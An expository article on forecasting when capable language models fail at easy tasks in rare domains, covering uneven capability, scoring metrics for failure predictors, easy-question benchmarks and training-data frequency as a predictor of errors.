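# Predicting when a capable AI model will fail at easy tasks in rare domains

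## What an easy task, a rare domain and a forecast of failure are

A large language model is a program that produces text. The strongest ones now solve research-level problems in mathematics but still fail at some tasks that most people would find trivial. Researchers call this pattern uneven capability, or jaggedness. It makes a model awkward to rely on, because a user who has seen it complete a hard task will expect it to complete an easy one.

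A failure predictor is any procedure that estimates the probability that a model will get a particular task wrong. It might be a formula based on word counts, a second model trained on the first one's record (called an assessor), or the model's own reply when asked how sure it is. With a good predictor, an assistant could warn its user, look something up, or hand the task to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, illustrates the value of prediction with two imaginary self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other performs better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because a human can take over at dusk.

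### How training makes some things rare

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the correct token slightly more probable. In post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer and, for work such as mathematics and code, rewarding correct answers.

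A fact that occurs in ten thousand pretraining documents leads to ten thousand small adjustments to the model in roughly the same direction, while the adjustments from a fact that occurs in only three may be cancelled out by those from other text. Post-training can also strengthen a skill that ordinary web text would have left weak, by having the model practise on thousands of problems. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports that such practice works well in maths and programming, where right and wrong are clear, and less well in creative writing or philosophy. "Rare in training" can therefore refer to pretraining or post-training, and outsiders have little access to the data from either stage for most leading models.

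### Where the idea of jaggedness came from

The image of a jagged frontier comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 product-development tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. A separate group had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed how the spreadsheet should be read. Of the consultants without GPT-4, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an overview of how to write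 prompts.

The researchers designed both assignments to be similarly complex, so consultants had no obvious way to tell which one the model would get wrong. They chose the brand assignment after several rounds of pretesting because GPT-4 struggled with it. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist in ordinary professional work, but not how common they are. The brand question also wasn't easy in the everyday sense, since about one in six consultants working without AI got it wrong.

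Truly easy tasks entered the discussion in July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted *Jagged Intelligence* on social media. He listed blunders by the best models of that summer, which ranked 9.11 above 9.9, counted only two r's in "barrier" and failed to see whether two circles overlap. He remarked that models do some tasks well and fail at others, and that it was "not always obvious which is which", whereas a person's abilities tend to rise together. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the expression for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, shows that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

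Metz notes that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 have since disappeared. Karpathy's diagnosis remains more interesting than his examples. He thought models mainly lacked "cognitive self-knowledge", and a model that had it could forecast its own failures.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, models this idea mathematically. It places all tasks along a line. Training produces random points on the line where the AI answers correctly, with an average density λ (a Poisson process), and the AI interpolates between them. Its expected error is small near a point and large in the middle of a gap. The average gap has length 1/λ, so scaling up, which roughly amounts to raising λ, shrinks the gaps. But gap lengths vary, and because long gaps take up more of the line, a randomly chosen task falls, on average, in a gap of length 2/λ, twice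 the average over all gaps. A user who can't see the points will therefore encounter larger errors than the average gap would suggest.

Gans's picture doesn't specify what the points correspond to inside a real network. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the network computes and uses them. Until they know this, the word "jagged" only describes a model's competence without explaining it.

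### Easy for whom, and rare in what way

A task can be called easy because people find it easy, because it takes few steps, or because a particular model nearly always gets it right. A task that is easy in one of these senses can be hard in another. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million written-out solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, including one that took it 88 moves. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the finish, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on an already solved board, and it had assigned its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

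A one-step task that a six-year-old could do was hard for this model, even though it could easily do an 88-step task. The cause was that puzzles starting near the solution were extremely rare in its training data. A random scramble has about a one in three million chance of lying within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none that close. Nearly finished positions were common in the data, but almost always as the end of a longer solution.

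Larger models show a similar mismatch with human difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) looked at models that grade children's short written answers. The models sometimes had trouble with items that humans graded consistently, and items on which human graders disagreed were not necessarily hard for them. Models also don't reliably estimate what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard test questions were for students correlated at only 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the real difficulty.

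Even whether a task is "easy for models" depends on which models are averaged. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics questions from 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions. Estimates based only on the 11 Qwen models matched both human ratings and overall error rates poorly. Forecasting one model's failures requires that model's own results, or a good substitute for them.

A task can be rare in several ways. It can ask for a rare fact. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of which American television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. The form of a task can be rare even when all its ingredients are familiar, as with the nearly solved puzzle. A whole language or format can also be rare, which affects everything asked in it. Some cases combine these kinds of rarity. The *International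 AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Those models are now at least a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

An easy task is one that most people, or most people who know the basics of the domain, complete correctly with little effort. A rare domain is a subject, language, format or task variant that seldom appears in a model's training text. Questions about everyday life in Ethiopia are easy for the people who live there, but the subject is rare in training text. Many rare questions are not easy, such as the one about that television station, which hardly anyone could name from memory.

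### What a forecast can be about

A forecast can cover a whole domain, a single task, or a single run of a task. A domain's failure rate helps someone decide whether to use a model there, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If a model fails 10% of questions in some language, a forecast of 0.1 for every question is right on average but doesn't distinguish the questions the model fails from the rest.

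A forecast for a single task has to account for randomness, because a language model usually draws each token from a probability distribution, and the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore run each task several times and compute its success rate p. They measure consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. A task that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, also use repeated runs to test elementary tasks.

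A predictor can make its forecast for a single run before the model answers, using only the task and what is known about the model, or afterwards, using the answer as well. *PIE* (2025) distinguishes anticipating success from judging a finished output, and points out that anticipation is harder but avoids having to produce the answer.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a predictor gives four tasks failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The model then fails the first and third tasks and succeeds at the other two.

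AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the predictor ranks tasks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. For failure forecasts, the bet is that a randomly drawn failed task had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn successful one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The example has four possible pairs. The failure at 0.9 ranks above both successes, and the failure at 0.3 ranks above the success at 0.1 but below the one at 0.4. The bet wins for three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

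The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this example, the score is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.67 / 4 = 0.1675. Lower scores are better, and most of this one comes from the failure to which the predictor gave a probability of only 0.3.

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies: of all the tasks with a forecast of 0.3, about 30% should fail. To measure it, researchers usually sort the forecasts into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual failure rate in each bin, weighted by the number of tasks in the bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on the choice of bins. The four tasks show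 how much. Two bins that meet at 0.5 give an ECE of 0.075, while a separate bin for each forecast gives 0.325. (Four tasks are far too few to judge calibration in practice.)

Ranking and calibration are different virtues, as two more predictors for the same tasks make clear. Predictor A is the one above.

| | Outcome | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | failed | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
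| Task 2 | succeeded | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Task 3 | failed | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Task 4 | succeeded | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | | 0.1675 | 0.466 | 0.25 |

Predictor B puts both failures above both successes, so its AUROC is perfect. But it never forecasts more than a 4% chance of failure, and half the tasks fail. An assistant that warned its user whenever B's forecast passed 20% would never give a warning. AUROC misses the problem because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Predictor C has the opposite defect: half the tasks fail, as it forecasts, but it cannot tell one task from another. (Its AUROC counts ties as half a win.)

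B is easier to repair than C. Someone with a record of past outcomes can correct the scale of B's forecasts without changing their order, but rescaling won't help C. The record has to come from similar tasks, which are scarce in rare domains.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it can mislead when failures are rare. If a model fails 2% of easy tasks, a predictor that always says 0.02 scores 0.0196, close to the perfect score of 0, without identifying which tasks will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues caution against comparing raw Brier scores across models for this reason. Randomness also limits how low the expected score can be. If a task fails in 30% of runs and nothing beforehand distinguishes those runs, the best possible forecast is 0.3, and its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

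An assistant can use forecasts to abstain, which means declining the riskiest requests. Coverage is the share of requests it still answers. With predictor A and full coverage, half the answers are wrong. Declining the task at 0.9 cuts coverage to 75% and the error rate to one in three. Also declining the task at 0.4, which the assistant would have answered correctly, cuts coverage to 50% and raises the error rate back to half. The error rate reaches zero only at 25% coverage, where the assistant gives just one of its two correct answers.

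Yona and colleagues estimated this loss of correct answers at a more realistic scale. They simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence, a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Most of the published results they reviewed for realistic factual questions had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

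## Which easy tasks the strongest models still fail, and whether rarity is the cause

With many of the blunders of 2024 gone, anyone who wants to study easy failures has to go looking for new ones. Kelly and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind for Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark they released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 elementary questions, 316 with an image and 228 in text only. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. (The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions for experts.)

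### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

The team began with posts on X and Reddit that showed new models failing at elementary tasks. It expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic or following a formatting rule. It then wrote new questions, called seeds, that had not appeared on the web.

Each seed had to test a single skill. Reviewers had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it with common sense or perception, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. In May and June 2026, the team tried each candidate four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, two Claude models and two versions of Gemini 3.1) and kept only the candidates that at least one model got wrong at least once.

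The final exam has 136 families of four questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

### Right once and right every time

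Let p again be a model's success rate over repeated runs of a question. Benchmarks usually report pass@1, which is p itself, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is right. Kelly and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that all k runs are right. If the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9, pass@1 is 90%, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. The exam's main score, family pass^4, is stricter because a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly in four runs each, for 16 correct answers in total. A model with p = 0.9 on every version would get credit for 18.5% of families.

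The team tested 18 models, running each question six times without web search or code. The top five scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal reports family scores of 80.5% for Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of the top five, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

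If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every run of every question, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families. This is encouraging for forecasting, because a predictor could not rank questions by their risk of failure if the errors fell evenly.

But how well clustered errors can be forecast depends on how they are spread within a family. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of Astra's errors are in the 7.6% of families it lost. It would then get about 29% of its answers in those families wrong. It might fail every version in a random 29% of runs, in which case the best possible forecast would be a 0.29 chance of failure. Or it might fail one version every time and the other three only occasionally, in which case someone who knew which version it always failed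 could forecast that failure with certainty.

Both kinds of failure, occasional and consistent, also occur in root-cause analysis, the work of tracing a fault to its source. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models on this work three times each. The weaker model solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not in others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher for the stronger model. Its advantage was mainly consistency, so a larger part of its remaining failures were cases it never solved. These are expert tasks, but if easy ones follow the same pattern, repeating a question will reveal fewer of the failures as models improve.

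The strongest models consistently fail some easy image questions. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a benchmark built by the AI companies Elorian and Scale AI, includes a question about whether two more white books would fit on a shelf of law journals. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT 6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Companies pick such examples to impress, and some of the benchmark's other official answers are debatable. For instance, one question's official answer is the bottom edge, and "the lower-left side" is marked wrong. Still, repeating the shelf question or trying another of these models would have produced the same wrong answer every time.

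### Ordinary subjects, unusual requests

Most of the exam concerns familiar things, such as mugs and neon signs, but a question about a familiar thing can still take a rare form. Few people have ever written down the colour of every third letter in a sign, so a question about it may be as unusual for a model as the nearly solved 15-puzzle was for Bhatia's model. The exam therefore doesn't rule out rarity as a cause. But a question is equally rare on every run, so rarity can at most explain why a model has a high failure rate on it, not why the model fails on one run and succeeds on another.

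Many of the errors also have a more immediate source in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that this total includes 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects. Since 58% of the questions include an image, these figures imply that models failed image questions at least about twice as often as text questions. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One would expect this if the model had misread the picture, because longer reasoning would start from the same mistake.

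Poor perception might itself result from training on too few images of the relevant kind, or too few captions that describe exactly where things are. The exam can't show whether it does, because nobody varied the training data.

### What the selection of questions does to the rates

Astra's 2.2% error rate on single tries is probably higher than its error rate on easy questions in everyday use, because the team threw out the questions that were easiest for models. These were the candidates that all five panel models answered correctly in all 20 runs.

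The filter also affects how consistent the failures look. A question that each panel model answers correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one error in 20 runs (1 − 0.95^20). Even at 99%, the chance is 18%. Many seeds could therefore have entered the exam because of one unlucky run. Newer models would usually solve such seeds and occasionally miss them, which matches the exam's reported results.

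The team also selected the subjects, starting from failures that had spread on social media and keeping those with what it calls "shock value", so the 73% share of visual errors describes this mix of questions. The top models' single-try scores are higher than the human raters' average of 90.8%, so the best models do at least as well as people on these questions. But they are less dependable than a user would expect from their skill at harder work, and this matters most when software runs them many times without supervision. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, a job that needs all 23 of its steps to succeed will fail more than half the time.

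### Adding examples of rare grammar

Testing rarity as a cause requires changing what a model sees in training. Renduchintala and Sumit Bhatia (2026) did this with English grammar in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They used BLiMP, which tests 67 grammatical patterns with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

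GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and scored below 50% on nine patterns. Its lowest score, 20.9%, was on pairs of sentences testing the word "ever", which is fine in "Only the guests that Ann knew had ever sung" but not in "The guests that only Ann knew had ever sung". A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so this one must have learned a cue that favored the wrong sentence.

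For each of the nine patterns, the researchers then trained a new model in the same way but replaced 1% of the text with synthetic documents. A larger language model wrote these documents in many genres, from news to poetry, and included about 3,000 examples of the pattern across them. The researchers also trained a control model, replacing 1% of its text with synthetic documents that did not target any pattern. They tried smaller percentages too, down to 0.01%, or about 30 example sentences.

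| Pattern, with a correct example | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | Targeted, 0.01% | Targeted, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the guests that Ann knew had ever sung" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 41.9% | 69.4% |
| "It's herself that Anna blamed" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| "Should Monica ever sing?" | 30.8% | 25.2% | 38.1% | 44.2% |
| "The sisters who trusted Peter hurt themselves" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

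Eight of the nine patterns improved with the full dose, though two of those, including the question with "ever", stayed below 50%. The pattern in the last row did not improve. It requires the model to connect "themselves" with the distant "sisters" and ignore the nearby "Peter". The researchers suspect that the distance and the distracting name together make this pattern hard, and that it may need many more examples.

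The second row is the best evidence that rarity causes these failures. About 30 sentences nearly doubled the score. Llama-3 70B, a far larger model trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6% on the same pattern. Evidently a model can be trained on that much text and still not learn what a few well-chosen sentences would teach it.

The smaller gains are less convincing because the researchers tested every model on every pattern, and text aimed at one pattern often changed the score on another. Documents written to teach the correct use of "there" with words such as "every" raised the score on the first pattern in the table from 20.9% to 45.4%, about half the gain from documents written for that pattern. On a pattern outside the table, documents written for it raised the score from 40.4% to 52.2%, and documents for the question with "ever" raised it to 49.5%. Either the patterns help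 each other or scores vary this much from one training run to the next. The researchers also didn't measure how often the nine patterns occur in web text, which they say is difficult to do. Extra examples could also help with a pattern that is fairly common but hard to learn, so the gains don't show that rarity caused the failures.

### A small task with known steps

Ioannis Tsiokos, in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, invented a task in which he knew every intermediate step that a correct answer requires. On each round, a network sees a board with four weights, each placed in one of five slots. If the weights in slot 1 add up to 12 or less, the board counts as low and turns a hidden switch off. If they add up to 24 or more, it counts as high and turns the switch on. Anything in between leaves the switch alone. The switch determines the odds for the next board:

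| Switch | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To predict these odds reliably, the network must work out which category slot 1 falls into (the lower layer of the task) and remember where earlier boards left the switch (the upper layer).

Tsiokos trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on the prediction alone. Their average error was at most one-thirtieth of his threshold for passing. But on some test sequences he constructed, their predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The distance between the two rows of the table is also (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.25, so the networks did about as badly on those sequences as if they had the switch in the wrong position.

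He then checked three later networks on all 24,435 possible combinations of slot totals. They misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. Of these, 57, 289 and 87 had a slot-1 total near the cutoffs (11 to 13 or 23 to 25), although such boards make up less than 4% of the total. Someone who knew the rules of the task could have guessed where the networks would fail without counting anything in the training data. Giving the networks more boards at the cutoffs didn't consistently fix the problem.

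Other experiments kept the training data the same and changed only how information moved through the network. In one, the networks also learned to output the slot totals, but the part that made the prediction didn't receive this output. These networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Feeding the output to that part cut the misreads to 117, 43 and 39.

The format of the information also mattered. The networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for every possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when he supplied the same totals as ordinary numbers.

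Training could also destroy a skill. One component had computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 test cases. After a single further update aimed only at the prediction, it got 393, 5 and 518 of them right.

Missing data can't account for these differences, so the coverage gaps that Gans's model describes explain only part of why capability is uneven. How large a part is unknown. Tsiokos trained only three networks for each condition, each with about 40,000 parameters, and could not explain 19 of the 42 failing sequences he examined. No one has tested whether large language models lose or misroute information in the same way.

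### Four causes and the signals that could reveal them

A predictor doesn't need to know why a model fails, but the cause affects which signals can work.

| Cause | What the failures look like | Signals that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Steady errors on a rare fact, language or form of task | Corpus counts; a search that finds little on the subject |
| Poor perception | Errors about position, direction or number in an image | A description of what the task demands; small changes to the image |
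| Run-to-run variation | Right on some runs and wrong on others | Repeated answers; perhaps the model's stated confidence |
| Learned shortcut | The same wrong answer on every run, often from several models | Variants of the task in which the shortcut gives a different answer; other models' past errors |

Run-to-run variation is the easiest to detect, since it takes only a few extra runs. Learned shortcuts are harder to detect because the model's answers agree across runs. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning questions and found that even seemingly idiosyncratic mistakes recurred across models. Asking a second model may therefore add little, but a record of earlier models' errors could help forecast a new model's. In the same study, people who got a question wrong once were nearly four times as likely to get it wrong again.

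The causes can also occur together. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model lacked data on nearly solved starting boards and fell back on a shortcut, playing moves that suit a scrambled board. Counting only the tiles and moves in the corpus would not have revealed this failure, because all of them were common. Someone would have had to think of counting starting positions too.

A predictor that only checks whether a model's internal activations contain the information a task requires can miss failures. In Tsiokos's networks, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could read the exact total of slot 1 for 97–98% of boards, but the networks still failed on particular sequences.

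## Forecasting failure from how often something appears in the training data

If a model fails because its training data lacked something, counting how often that thing appears in the data should help forecast the failure. Researchers have mostly tried this with facts, where it is fairly clear what to count.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a language model would hallucinate, meaning state plausible falsehoods, if its training data contained no falsehoods. They considered a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from any rule or pattern.

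Their argument uses an estimate by Alan Turing that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If we hide a random statement from a corpus with 100 million statements of people's birthdays, the rest of the corpus still contains that person's birthday unless the hidden statement was the only one to give it. So the chance of hiding a birthday that appears nowhere else equals the share of statements with no duplicate. If that share is 20%, about 20% of the next birthday statements people write will concern birthdays missing from the corpus.

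A base model imitates its training text, and text about a birthday usually gives a date, so the model gives one too. If a birthday doesn't appear in the training text, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a fixed set and independent of the answers to other questions. They proved that for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

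error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the training data, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the minimum, if this varies by question). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E, taken together, and how often those answers occur in the kind of text it imitates.

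Suppose 20 million of the 100 million statements concern people who appear once, and the other 80 million concern 2 million better-known people, with 40 statements each. Then s is 0.2. With 364 wrong dates, 2/E is 0.0055, and the term with N is 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) therefore gets at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. With a million statements and the same s, the lower bound drops to 7.7%.

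The 20% is a share of statements, not people. In this example, 91% of the people appear only once. The error rate also holds only if users ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. Someone who works in a rare domain asks about obscure things far more often than the text mentions them, and so should expect more errors.

Kalai and Vempala's original proof also assumes that each document states at most one fact, that these statements are all true, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. One of their examples is a statement of who ate what, when, where and why. They have to exclude people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model could guess those meals.

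Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a table and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but would be a badly calibrated model of text. Post-training can move a model in this direction, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. The bound therefore covers base models but not the assistants that people use. Even in a controlled setting, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination as qualitative, rather than as a formula for exact rates.

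The 18% figure is an average over the domain, so it doesn't identify which answers will be wrong. The theory does imply a better predictor, which is whether a fact appears in the training data at all. In the theory's idealized world, a model can memorize a birthday stated only once, so nearly all its errors are on birthdays missing from the corpus. Real networks also get many facts wrong that they have seen several times, and we can only find out how many by measuring.

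### Removing documents and training again

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. Much later work builds on this measurement. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of that year, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

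Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest training documents, and many of these questions are easy for anyone who has the right page open.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents cause the correct answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both of a question's entities, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents, but only slightly worse on those that had few, because the first model had already failed most of them.

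So the documents do matter. But every deletion took the count to zero, so the experiment compares having some documents with having none. It doesn't show what would happen if a fact with 10 documents had 100.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated the measurement with more careful counting. They used nanochat, a family of small models with a public pretraining corpus of 97 million documents. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents with a keyword search, kept those that contained the correct answer, and had another language model check whether the passage answered the question. This check was needed because a text can contain the right words by accident. For a question about who had won the women's college basketball championship, the search found a document that contained the answer, South Carolina, but was reporting another team's loss to South Carolina.

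The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when only 1 to 5 did. The models with 561 million parameters got almost everything wrong, however often the answer occurred. How much a given number of documents helps therefore depends on the model.

### From a question to a probability

Turning a count into a forecast takes several steps:

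1. Find the entities. A program called an entity linker matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so that "Buffalo" can mean a football team in one sentence and a city in the next. A plain text search can't tell them apart. In a comparison on Wikipedia by Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, the share of search results that really concerned the entity fell as low as 27% for text search. It stayed above 97% for an index built with entity linking.
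2. Link the aliases. "Dante", "Dante Alighieri" and "Alighieri" should all add to one count. Ideally "the poet" should too, where it refers to him.
3. Query an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a fast one based on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the sorted order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are neighbours in this list, so a program only has to find the first and the last of them. The index takes 7 bytes per token and covers 5 trillion tokens. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average. It can also look for combinations, such as documents with "Florence" and either "Dante" or "Alighieri".
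4. Take the logarithm, after adding 1 so that zero has one. Ten extra documents can make a difference to a fact that had five, but hardly to one that had five million.
5. Fit a curve from count to accuracy, using questions that the model has already answered.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted such a curve for eight small models that they had trained on English Wikipedia. They matched names and aliases by text search and counted a fact whenever both of its entities appeared in the same sentence. Their formula for a count of x is

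P(correct) = 1 − L₀ − x₀/(1 + x)^α

L₀ is the error rate that no amount of repetition removes, and it came out at 0. The value of x₀ was 0.88. The exponent α differs between models, and a higher one means that a model gains more from each repetition. It ranged from 0.084 for a small GPT-2 to 0.120 for a medium-sized Llama, which gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Sentences with both entities | GPT-2, 209 million parameters | Llama, 360 million parameters |
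|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 71% |

The 12% accuracy on facts with a count of zero has several possible explanations. The count misses some sentences that state the fact, and a model can work out some facts from others. The test was also multiple choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses.

From 10 sentences to 10,000, each tenfold increase gives Llama another 9 to 15 percentage points. BLOOM gained about 10 points per tenfold increase over a similar range. This is the basis for the claim that the error rate falls log-linearly with popularity, meaning by a fixed amount for each multiplication of the count. As a rough description of the middle of the range, that's fair. It can't be a law, because a straight line would eventually give an error rate below zero. (Kandpal and colleagues do report a log-linear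 relation, but between a model's size and its accuracy.)

The fitted curve is also too low for the most frequent facts. On facts that appeared in at least 1,024 sentences, these two models scored 83% and 85%, well above what the formula gives even at 10,000. Judging by the reported accuracies, only about 3% of the facts were that frequent, so they had little influence on the fit. A forecaster who trusted the formula would warn too often about well-known facts.

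### A steep curve can give a weak forecast

Curves like these describe averages over many questions. Suppose half of a model's questions have 10 relevant documents and half have 10,000, and the model correctly answers 25% of the rare questions and 55% of the common ones, much as BLOOM did. A predictor that ranks every rare question as riskier than every common one will put 62.5% of the failures in the risky half, along with 31.25% of the successes. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.625 − 0.3125)/2, or about 0.66. This example favours the predictor because it leaves out questions with middling counts.

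A split with a larger accuracy gap can predict failure even less well if few questions fall on one side of it. Splitting the Llama model's facts at 1,024 sentences separates a group with 85% accuracy from one with 33%, but the better group is so small that the split has an AUROC of only about 0.54. Knowing which group a question falls in helps very little unless it is in the small one.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested how well training-data counts predict errors on individual questions. They used RedPajama, an open model family with a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, and averaged the corpus counts of short runs of tokens from each question. These averages predicted errors on general-knowledge questions with an AUROC of about 0.6. When the question was about a passage included in the prompt,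 the counts of the question's words had no measurable relation to errors.

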